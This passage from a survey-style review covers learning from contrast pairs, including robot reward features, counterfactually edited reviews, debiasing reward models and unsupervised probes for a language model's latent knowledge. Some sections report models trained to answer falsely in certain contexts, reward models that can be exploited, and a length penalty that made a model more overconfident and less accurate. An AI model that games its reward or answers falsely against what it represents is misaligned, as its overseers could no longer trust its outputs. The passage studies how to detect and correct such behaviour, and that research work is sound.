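Exams would also have helped somewhat with the five-cell learner. The learner would have given the same answer for cells 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the teacher would have known that it couldn't tell them apart. But no choice of examples could then have taught it the difference.

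### The same items in a different arrangement

Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, measured what happens when a teacher is unaware that the student arranges things differently. *Representational alignment* is the degree to which two agents' internal descriptions match in which items are similar and which are different. In their task, called GRADE, the teacher and the student each have a grid of the same items, and each sees items that are close together on their own grid as similar. Each item belongs to a category. The teacher reveals the label of one item per category, and the student guesses the rest.

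The experimenters could lower the alignment by swapping items on one of the grids, and raise the teacher's error rate by giving the teacher wrong labels. This let them vary what the teacher knows independently of how the teacher sees the items.

The simulated student gives each item the label of the nearest example. The teacher assumes the student works this way and picks examples from the middle of each category, as they appear on the teacher's own grid. When each quarter of a six-by-six grid is one category and the student's grid matches the teacher's, the student labels every item correctly. But if the example from the top left quarter sits at the bottom right of the student's grid, the student gives its label to the wrong neighbours. This happens even though the teacher's labels are all correct and the student's grid contains every item.

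Across the simulations, students of error-prone teachers with high alignment often did better than students of accurate teachers with low alignment. At a given error rate, higher alignment was always better unless the teacher made too many errors for it to matter.

The researchers then had simulated teachers teach 480 people. The items were either blank cells in a six-by-six grid or stick-figure dinosaurs in a seven-by-seven grid, arranged by features such as body length and neck angle. Each category filled either a quarter of the grid or a single column. Combining the two item types, two category shapes and six levels of alignment gave 24 conditions of 20 people each.

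People generally learned more from better-aligned teachers. The researchers report that people were about as accurate with an error-free teacher whose alignment was 0.3 as with a teacher whose alignment was 0.8 and error rate was 40%. The relation was less orderly when the categories were columns. Alignment and average accuracy correlated at 0.86 for the dinosaurs but at 0.59 for the blank cells, which could be chance with only six levels. Some people filled in the columns as if they were completing a tiling pattern, and the teacher had not planned for such students.

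Testing every combination would have cost too much, so the researchers simulated the teacher's mistakes by changing some of the correct labels after people had answered, then marking the answers again. With four categories and 40% of the labels changed at random, someone who had got 90% right would be expected to score about 55%. The comparison shows that poor alignment lowered people's scores about as much as this re-marking did. It doesn't show how people would respond to a teacher who is often wrong, whom they might come to distrust.

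Sucholutsky and colleagues describe further limits. Their simulated students are far simpler than people and, unlike real students, never change how they arrange the items. The simulated students also had only one lesson and no indication of how reliable the teacher was.

A teacher who knows the student's arrangement can choose examples to suit it. With one simulated student, this worked as well as full alignment. The benefit fell quickly as the class grew, because examples that suited one student's grid were wrong for another's. The researchers also assigned 1,000 simulated students to 30 teachers based on both alignment and error rate. Average accuracy was 39%, the same as when every student went to the most accurate teacher, though the best tenth of students did a little better. An exhaustive search for the best assignment reached 49%, so alignment mattered, but the researchers estimated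 its effect too roughly to capture most of the possible gain.

### Robots with a missing feature

A household robot that learns a reward from its owner faces both problems, since its features may be incomplete and it can't expect the owner to know which ones it has. It first has to detect that something is missing. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes an earlier method that checks how well the robot's known features explain a person's correction. If no weighting of those features explains why a person pushed the arm, the push may concern something the robot doesn't record. The five-cell learner could have used the same kind of clue. However, the check won't catch a misread contrast, because the wrong feature fully explains the correction.

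*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a method in which people tell a robot what is wrong. When someone tells a robot carrying coffee not to spill it on the laptop, a language model checks whether the robot's current features cover that instruction. If they don't, it proposes a new one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes code to compute it. It can also broaden a feature, such as from laptops to all electronics, and remove features that don't matter. The robot then learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each feature.

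Being able to broaden and remove features, as well as add them, helped. In simple navigation tasks, an earlier method that could only add features scored 1.00 out of 1 when a feature was missing, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. The approach that can do all three works because the person and the language model already share a vocabulary. The robot must also be able to compute what the words describe. To broaden "laptop" to "electronics", for instance, it needs text descriptions of the objects' properties.

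People can also point to what matters. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), a person teaching a robot to make coffee attaches markers to the relevant objects and explains the actions in words. Without such help, the robot may learn to reach for the spot beside a bowl if the bowl always stands next to the cup during the demonstrations. The robot learns from the markers and words to extract the relevant features from its camera images, and after training it no longer needs the markers or words. People who used the method needed fewer demonstrations and less time overall, and their robots performed better in new situations. A marker works much like an added row in Haug and colleagues' matrix, and the teacher doesn't need to know the other rows.

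Sometimes the robot has the feature but can't tell whether it matters. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who always keeps a cup upright but carries it past a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to think about it. Their robot looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them, and tells the person which one it is unsure about. It has to know the candidate features beforehand, so it couldn't detect one it lacks.

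Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. When the robot had named the feature it was uncertain about, further demonstrations improved the learned reward slightly, by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward got worse by 0.018 when people had no guidance, and by 0.016 when they had instead watched the robot carry out the task. Those who watched often misjudged from the robot's behaviour which feature it was uncertain about.

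The improvement depended on the robot assuming that people had concentrated on the feature it had named, and giving that feature more weight when it interpreted their new demonstrations. Without this assumption, the same demonstrations made the reward worse by 0.017. When the researchers applied the assumption in all three conditions, the differences between the conditions were no longer statistically significant. As with Winston's covenants, the demonstrations were useful because teacher and learner both knew what the lesson was about.

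Ngui and colleagues come closest to teaching a robot by near misses. When someone drags a robot arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the edge of the table, takes a longer path and changes its posture. Any of these changes might be the point of the correction, so they keep the robot's motion fixed and let the person move the laptop. This rules out every explanation based on the robot's motion.

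They tested this with a cup standing next to the laptop, where the robot had to avoid only the laptop. When the arm moved in the examples, every method they tried learned to avoid the area where both objects had stood. When the laptop moved in the examples, one method learned roughly the right feature. Its builders had given it each object's position relative to the robot's hand, the distance between them and the type of object. Two methods that worked out such relations themselves learned to avoid too wide an area.

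An older method, FERL, never learned that the lesson was about the laptop. It receives the robot's state and the objects' coordinates, so it could in principle calculate the distance to the laptop, but it has no ready-made feature for that distance. Ngui and colleagues attribute the failure to too little information about the scene in FERL's input. In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. FERL also has no feature for whether a cup is open, and it learned the same rule for open and closed cups.

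Moving the laptop shows which object matters but not which relation, because the move changes the laptop's distance from the arm, the cup and the edge of the table. The researchers also made all the example movements themselves and left a study of how other people would edit a scene to future work.

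## Texts edited to differ in one attribute

When someone moves a laptop to teach a robot, the robot's builders can at least list the distances that change, but someone who edits a text has no such list. Changing "gripping" to "dull" in a film review changes the verdict, but it also shortens the review and replaces a vivid word with a plain one. Researchers have still tried to create near misses by editing text, first to train programs that classify sentences and later to correct the goals of language models.

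### Film reviews with the verdict reversed

A program that learns from ordinary film reviews picks up whatever tends to accompany a good or bad verdict. A program trained on the original reviews in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) counted "romantic" towards a good verdict and "horror" towards a bad one, although neither word expresses an opinion.

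Online workers earned 65 cents for each review they revised. They had to reverse the review's verdict, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed a "worst" scene to a "wildest" one and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" to suggest sarcasm. The original reviews and their edited versions together make up *counterfactually augmented data*.

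When a worker edits a negative review of a horror film to make it favourable, the word "horror" stays in the text. It then appears once with each verdict, so it no longer helps the program to predict either. Because the workers leave irrelevant words like this unchanged, nobody has to list them.

The table gives the percentage of reviews that two programs classified correctly. One weighs only individual words. The other, BERT, is a language model that had already learned from a large body of text. Guessing would score 50%.

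| Training reviews | Word weights, tested on originals | Word weights, tested on edits | BERT, tested on originals | BERT, tested on edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edits | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The word-weighing program learned too little about opinions from the originals to do better than guessing on the edited texts, and doubling the number of originals barely helped. Training on both kinds fixed this but made the program slightly less accurate on the originals. Kaushik and colleagues also tested five programs on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, programs trained on the mixture did better than those trained on the same number of originals alone.

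The edits weren't clean near misses, though. When two workers edited the same review, their changes overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% in the longest reviews. Evidently, many different small edits can reverse a review's verdict. BERT could also learn to tell edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy. Both sets contained equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so it couldn't have used the verdict to tell them apart and must have detected some other trace of the workers' editing.

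### What the editors did not change

If leaving a word unchanged teaches a program to ignore it, the program will also ignore relevant words that nobody edited. Joshi and He (2021) examine this problem in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*.

Their main example comes from a task in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. When an editor replaces "eating" with "drinking", the second sentence contradicts the first. The pair shows that the verb matters. But "two" appears in both versions, which have opposite labels, just as "horror" did, so a program that learned only from such pairs would have no basis for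 rejecting "three children".

Joshi and He analyse the effect in a simple model. Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and several numerical features. On average, a feature is higher by some amount when the label is +1 and lower by the same amount when it is −1. Valid features keep this relation to the label everywhere, while spurious ones lose it in new data. An edit reverses the label and moves the edited features to values typical of the new label. The learner then weights the features to best predict the labels.

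Suppose four valid features have an average shift of 0.5, one spurious feature has a shift of 1, and all five have a variance of 1. The model then gives these weights. The error is the mean squared difference from the scores of the best rule that ignores the spurious feature, measured on data where that feature is random.

| Training data | Weight of first valid feature | Weight of each other valid feature | Weight of spurious feature | Error |
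|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Originals and edits to the first valid feature | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Originals and edits to all four valid features | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, editing one valid feature makes the learner discard the spurious feature, as intended, but also the other three valid ones. The learner would have done better without the edits. Joshi and He prove that this happens whenever the edited features carry too little of the valid information.

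They then sorted real edits by type and trained a language model on 1,400 examples at a time, half originals and half edits of a single type. The table shows its accuracy on each type of edit.

| Training data | Swapped words | Inserted words | Changed quantities | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Swapped words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
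| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on swapped or inserted words helped with edits of the same type and hurt on the other types shown. Training on replaced phrases carried over better, probably because that category is broad enough to include many of the others. The harm didn't appear in a second task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, where training on swapped words beat ordinary training on all five types of edit. But only 683 of the 9,427 training examples in that task were edits, so the model could still learn the features that the editors had missed by training on the ordinary examples.

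Using more types of edit without adding examples improved accuracy on sentences from another source. Collecting more edits of the usual kind helped much less. Beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary data worked better. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) had already reached a similar conclusion in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*.

Editors' habits can also create new spurious features. Inserting "not" is an easy way to make one sentence contradict another, and negation words accompanied contradictions even more often in the edited data than before editing. A program trained on this data partly learned to look for "not" instead of contradiction. On sentences that contained a negation word but were not contradictions, its accuracy was 55.7%, compared with 63.3% after training on ordinary examples.

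### Testing what a reward model rewards

A *reward model* is a program that scores a language model's answers. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers where someone preferred one to the other, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. If long answers score well regardless of their content, the language model learns to pad its answers.

To find out whether a reward model rewards length, a researcher can have another language model lengthen an answer without changing anything else, and then score both versions. This is a better test than comparing the average scores of long and short answers, because the long ones may also be more informative. Editing answers this way also works for testing politeness or any other attribute that the rewriting model can change on request.

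In practice, the rewriting model changes other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that the language model GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. Their method, *RATE*, therefore uses a second rewrite to restore the original attribute, and compares the two rewrites. Since the model produced both, both should have had their typos corrected.

Let R(y) be the score of answer y, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be rewrites of y with and without the attribute. If the original answer has the attribute, its estimated effect is

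R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

If the original lacks it, the estimate is

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

Both formulas subtract the score without the attribute from the score with it. RATE averages the results over many answers.

Reber and colleagues tested this with an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with one. One of these began "It wsa great to see". GPT-4o dropped the "It" and corrected the spelling, then put "It" back in the second rewrite. A review without typos began "My girlfriend". GPT-4o changed this to "An ex-girlfriend" and then to "My ex-girlfriend", so the rewrites also changed a current girlfriend to a former one.

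| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect of a vowel, using one rewrite | Effect of a vowel, using two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 | −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0 | −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1 |
| Average | | | | −1.0 | −0.05 |

With one rewrite, the reward model appears to penalise initial vowels by a full point, although it is actually penalising typos. With two rewrites, this apparent effect almost disappears. In the full experiment, the one-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as typos became more frequent, while RATE's two-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

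Reber and colleagues prove that the errors cancel on average if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the score is additive with the attribute's effect. Rewrites that change length could easily violate the first condition. Suppose the rewriting model adds a helpful example whenever it lengthens an answer and deletes one whenever it shortens an answer. If the example raises the score by 2 points and length itself has no effect, RATE will estimate that length adds 2 points, however many answers it averages.

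On several leading reward models, the simple comparison of averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. One of the models was meant to correct another's biases, including the bias towards long answers. By RATE's estimates, it had improved less than it seemed to and may have begun to penalise complexity.

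The rewriting model edits texts according to its own feature vocabulary. The instruction "more helpful" produces different rewrites from "more helpful, providing additional relevant information", so the wording partly determines which attribute the researcher is measuring. Some texts don't have the attribute. When told to vary the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the model produced a question about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues check for such cases by reading the rewrites.

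### From measuring to teaching

RATE can tolerate imperfect pairs because it averages over them, but a reward model in training learns from each pair, including its unintended differences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses edited pairs for both measurement and training, covering length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

They used double rewrites to make 100 pairs for each attribute and asked three people to judge each pair. The reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases, and in more than half of those involving jargon or vagueness. A slight imbalance in the training data may have been enough to cause the disagreement over jargon. When only one of two answers in that data contained jargon, people had preferred it 54.4% of the time.

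To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the attribute and added it to the answer that people had rejected. Further training on these pairs reduced overall disagreement to 32.5% without noticeably lowering general performance. However, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had already favored lists about as much as people did, and flattery less, so training them against these attributes moved them further from people's preferences.

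The design of the pairs makes such overshooting likely. The rejected answer is both the worse one and the one with the list, so the learner can fit the pair by treating lists as a fault. To teach the learner that lists don't matter, the teacher has to show it two equally good answers, one with a list and one without, and label them a tie.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, by Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), presents Crome, a method that combines ordinary contrasts with ties. A language model first lists attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one attribute, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

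Crome makes its ties without further rewriting, by pairing two existing answers with an unrelated question. For example, a long, clear account of photosynthesis and a short, muddled one are equally useless to someone asking about train times, so the two should get the same score. The researchers also tried making ties by paraphrasing, but a paraphrase can change what an answer says. Using an unrelated question avoids this problem, though a reward model might learn to ignore length only when neither answer is relevant.

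With one base model, Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method of adding training pairs. Crome also did better on 21 of 23 kinds of change that shouldn't affect the ranking of answers, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions. But on RewardBench's difficult chat questions, it did worse than RRM in three of six combinations of base model and training format.

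Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, the error depends only weakly on the number of irrelevant attributes, so the teacher doesn't have to list them. But the theorem assumes that each rewrite changes one relevant attribute and nothing else, whereas making an answer clearer often makes it longer. The teacher still needs a list of the relevant attributes. If the language model leaves one out, as with the number of children in Joshi and He's example, no rewrite will be made to vary it. The learner may still pick it up from the original preferences, which remain in the training data.

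### Choosing pairs by the learner's mistakes

Two methods from 2026 take into account what the learner currently gets wrong. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) study language models trained directly on preferences, where the model's own probabilities imply a score for each answer. If m is the difference between the scores of two tied answers, the strength of the correction is proportional to tanh(m/2). When the model already scores the answers equally, m is zero and so is the correction. Moya and colleagues suggest choosing the ties with the largest differences. In their experiments, this achieved about the same correction as random selection while using fewer ties.

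Some ties can increase the model's reliance on irrelevant features, because correcting one feature's weight also shifts the weights of others. Faulty ties are another risk, because the theory assumes that the two answers are exactly equal in quality. If a rewrite has introduced a factual error, a good model should score the answers differently, and a selection rule that looks for large differences would tend to pick that pair.

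*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edited answers only as probes. Before training, simple rules produce versions of the preferred answers with different formatting, wording or tone. The reward model scores these versions during training, and if the edits change its scoring a lot, the original pair counts for less in the next update. On the hard part of a test called RM-Bench, this raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a smaller model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for a larger one. The smaller model still did no better than guessing between two answers. When the researchers measured sensitivity just once, before training, its accuracy fell to 38.5%. They acknowledge that their edits sometimes remove useful content or leave the superficial cue in place.

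### The attributes nobody lists

Even with a perfect rewriting model, a teacher would have to decide what to change. Two scenes described by ten yes-or-no features can differ in 1,023 ways, and nobody knows how many features a paragraph has. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five high-quality reward models and found that the familiar problems with length, flattery and overconfidence persisted. It also found less familiar problems, including a bias towards the styles of particular language models and another related to the order of answers.

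Many corrections for reward-model biases still start from a fixed list of attributes. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers length, paragraphs, overlap, exclamation marks and bold text, and acknowledges that the method may not extend to other biases. *BiasReducer* (2026) points out that reward models can rely on many attributes, whose importance varies between data sets. It chooses its corrections separately for each data set, but from attributes defined in advance.

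In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to work without a list of attributes. Their program reads two answers that a reward model has scored differently and describes, in ordinary language, a behaviour that might explain the difference. A rewriting model then adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes only if the lower score rises and the higher one falls.

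After the program was trained on the results of such tests, its explanations passed between 38% and 48% of the time, depending on the models involved. A failure could mean that the explanation was wrong or that the rewrite had changed something else. He and colleagues used the explanations that seemed unrelated to quality to make new training pairs, which made the reward models harder to exploit on two tests. The program can find attributes its builders didn't think of, but only those it can put into words and the rewriting model can change.

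An attribute that nobody tracks can also become more important when developers correct another one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward that penalised long answers. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (the word fragments that such models process). But the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither change occurred without the penalty. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have thought the correction had worked.

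This experiment subtracted points for length rather than using edited pairs, but the argument applies to any correction aimed at a single attribute. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can establish whether a correction removed a bias or shifted the pressure to another attribute. This holds even if the test includes the true quality of every answer, because the outcome depends on what the language model writes after training on the corrected reward. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

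They recommend training or selecting answers with the corrected reward, then measuring the answers' quality along with their length, confidence and flattery. These measurements can show whether the pressure has moved to one of the listed attributes, but it could still have moved to one that nobody measured.

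## Contrast pairs read through a language model's activations

A language model turns the original and edited versions of a text into two lists of numbers, called activations, which a researcher can compare. If the model has a feature for the attribute of interest, such as whether a statement is true, the difference between the lists may reveal it. The learner here is a *probe*, a small program that reads the activations, rather than the model itself. The probe's vocabulary consists of whatever the model represents.

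### Yes and no appended to the same question

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used a method called *contrast-consistent search* to try to recover a model's latent knowledge, even when its output is false, without giving the probe any right answers. (Collin Burns is not the Burns who studied Garner interference.)

1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and make two texts from it, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No".
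2. Run the model on both texts and record the activations, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).
3. Normalise them. From each "Yes" activation, subtract the average over all the "Yes" texts, and do the same for the "No" texts.
4. Fit a probe p that turns a normalised activation into a number between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the text is true. The probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and squeezes it into that range.

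Training chooses the weights that minimise the average of this loss over all the questions:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The squared bracket penalizes inconsistency, and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The minimum term penalizes low confidence, which prevents the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

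To get a probe's answer to a question, Burns and colleagues averaged p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and checked whether the result was above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine whether a result above 0.5 means yes or no, so they scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy.

Normalisation is needed because the two texts in every pair differ both in their last word and in whether they are true, which makes the contrast ambiguous. The last word differs in the same way in every pair, but "Yes" makes some texts true and others false. Subtracting the averages therefore removes the difference in last word and leaves the difference in truth.

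This works only if the right answers are mixed. Suppose one of the model's features is +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. If half the right answers are "Yes", the feature averages 0 over the "Yes" texts, so subtracting the average doesn't change it. If 90% are "Yes", the average is 0.8. Subtraction then turns +1 into 0.2 and −1 into −1.8, and the feature's variance falls from 1 to 0.36. If every right answer is "Yes", the feature always matches the last word, and subtraction removes both. Burns and colleagues had balanced their data sets, which requires knowing the right answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* later pointed this out and showed that unbalanced answers can make the method fail, so the method isn't entirely free of labels.

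In early tests on ten data sets and five language models, probes trained without labels averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their tendency to favour one answer. Probes trained on the right answers reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that the unlabelled method missed. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with questions answered wrongly. This did not mislead most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

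### Any property of the question will do

Burns and colleagues argued that few features in a language model besides truth would satisfy the consistency requirement. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that almost any feature satisfies it.

Their first theorem concerns any yes-or-no property of the questions, however irrelevant. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The property might be that the question mentions an animal. Now take the probe with

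p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

The consistency term is [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0. The confidence term is min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0, because one of those two numbers is always 0. Neither term can be negative, so no probe has a lower loss. The probe's answer to the question is ½[h(q) + h(q)] = h(q), which depends only on whether the question mentions an animal.

A thousand questions have 2^1000 such properties. "The right answer is yes" is one of them, and the loss gives it no advantage over the rest.

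A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Replacing both of a question's probabilities with 1 minus their value reverses the probe's answer but leaves the loss unchanged, as long as the confidence term treats 0 and 1 alike. By choosing which questions to reverse, one can turn any probe into one that reports any other property with the same loss.

The theorems don't establish that a probe limited to weighted sums can express these properties, or that training would find them. One reason to doubt it is that "mentions an animal" is equally true of both texts in a pair, so a probe that read this feature directly would give both the same probability. If it gave both a probability of 1, its consistency term would be (1 + 1 − 1)² = 1, the worst possible value.

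Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what probes learn in practice. They used film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Each text gave a review and then called it positive or negative. They added a meaningless word to the end of every text, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. Both texts in a pair got the same word.

The probes classified the reviews well without the extra words, but with them accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many had instead learned to tell "Banana" reviews from "Shed" reviews, some with 100% accuracy. The probes differed only in their random starting weights.

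In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain how a word that both texts share can do this. A language model may represent features and also combinations of them, such as whether the text says "positive" if and only if it ends in "Banana".

| The text says | It ends in | "Positive" if and only if "Banana" |
|---|---|---|
| positive | Banana | +1 |
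| negative | Banana | −1 |
| positive | Shed | −1 |
| negative | Shed | +1 |

This feature has the same form as Miller's "Minnesotan". It takes opposite values in the two texts of every pair, so a probe that reads it can be consistent and confident. It also averages zero over the "positive" texts, so normalisation doesn't remove it. Truth has the same form, since a text is true when it says "positive" if and only if the review is favourable. These properties therefore don't distinguish the if-and-only-if condition the researcher intended from others of the same form.

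Real data sets don't have "Banana" added to their examples, so Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural prompt. It introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. The prompt encourages this result, since it tells the model that people copy Alice and then has a new speaker answer. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the probes may have tracked only whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than anyone's opinion.

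In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice sorting other texts by topic but didn't state her opinion of the text in question. She was always correct except on texts about companies, which she sorted wrongly on purpose because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. Two simpler methods that also work without labels still classified the company texts correctly.

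These contrasts are ambiguous because the researcher sees the normalised texts in a pair as differing only in whether the verdict is right, but their activations also differ in whether it agrees with Alice. Since her opinions were random, she disagreed with the right verdict in many pairs, and a learner like Winston's would have used those pairs to rule out one of the two features. The probe was trained without labels showing which text in each pair was the positive example, so it couldn't rule out either feature and learned whichever difference was most prominent.

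The other two failures can occur too. If a model has no feature for whether an obscure claim is true, the contrast is invisible, and the probe will pick up some unrelated difference. If the model represents only what a typical author would say about the claim, the researcher's pair becomes a misread contrast. Farquhar and colleagues expect other people's beliefs to be a lasting problem. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict text from the internet, and each set of beliefs is roughly consistent.

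### Labels, clusters and a count of directions

The simplest repair is to train the probe with labels. Probes trained this way did well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, including those with Alice and "Banana". The model had therefore represented the sentiment of the reviews throughout, but the contrast had failed to single it out.

But people can label only the questions they can answer, and the original hope was to learn what a model knows beyond those. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) gives some grounds for optimism. It tested models that had learned to give false answers in certain contexts. In the middle layers, probes carried over well from easy questions to hard ones, and from contexts where the model answered truthfully to contexts where it didn't, even when the probes were trained without labels. But "true" and "what an informed person would say" agree on every question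 that people can label correctly, much as "green" and "grue" agree on every emerald examined so far. If a model represents both, those labels can't separate them.

Laurito and colleagues looked for a fix that needs no labels. They average the two activations in each pair, which cancels whatever has opposite values in the two texts and keeps what they share, such as "Banana". They then cluster these averages with a standard algorithm and normalise the activations within each cluster. In the "Banana" cluster, every "positive" text has the value +1 in the table above, so subtracting their average leaves 0. Truth remains after this step because the cluster contains both favourable and unfavourable reviews.

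The table shows the accuracy of the probes on the language model Mistral-7B. The principal-component probe is a simpler method that takes the direction in which the pair differences vary most and does not use consistency.

| Distraction | Contrast-consistent search | With clusters | Principal component | With clusters | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
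| Alice's stated opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |

The repair recovers much of the loss, but it would fail if the clusters separated favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. All the "positive" texts in a cluster would then have the same truth value, and subtracting the cluster's average would remove that information. Laurito and colleagues report that in practice the averages seem to contain no information about the right answers, but say that this needs more study.

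They also found the original problem milder than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Before the repair, most of the Mistral probes did no better than chance on the reviews when Alice gave an opinion, but only a few had learned to predict her opinion. The experiment with companies didn't replicate on any of three models.

Farquhar and colleagues had found another weakness, that the wording of the prompt affects the result, and clustering did not fix it. Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral about common misconceptions in three ways. Contrast-consistent probes were right 66% of the time with a plain question, 73% with an instruction to take each claim literally and avoid popular myths, and 76% when the same instruction was addressed to a "Professor Smith". Labelled probes scored 81% with all three prompts, so the right answers were equally available each time and only became easier to find.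 Laurito and colleagues suggest instead that the prompts change the quality of the knowledge the model simulates.

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) examined why contrast-consistent search works when it does. The method classified 93% of Amazon reviews correctly. It scored 94% with only the confidence term and 67% with only the consistency term. The logic of statements and their denials, which had motivated the method, therefore contributed little to its accuracy. The confidence term steers the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, and in well-made pairs the intended feature is often one of those directions.

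They replaced the search with a calculation that has an exact solution. Give each direction v a score,

−average of (v · x⁺)(v · x⁻),

where x⁺ and x⁻ now stand for the normalised activations. A direction with values of 2 and −2 in the two texts contributes 4, while a direction with 2 in both contributes −4. The direction with the highest score is the best candidate for the feature. The calculation also gives the next best direction at right angles to it, then the next, each with its own score.

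The pairs isolate a single feature if one score stands out, but the contrast is ambiguous if several are high. STUDENT similarly counted differences using a vocabulary that Barnwell had supplied, whereas this count uses the language model's own vocabulary.

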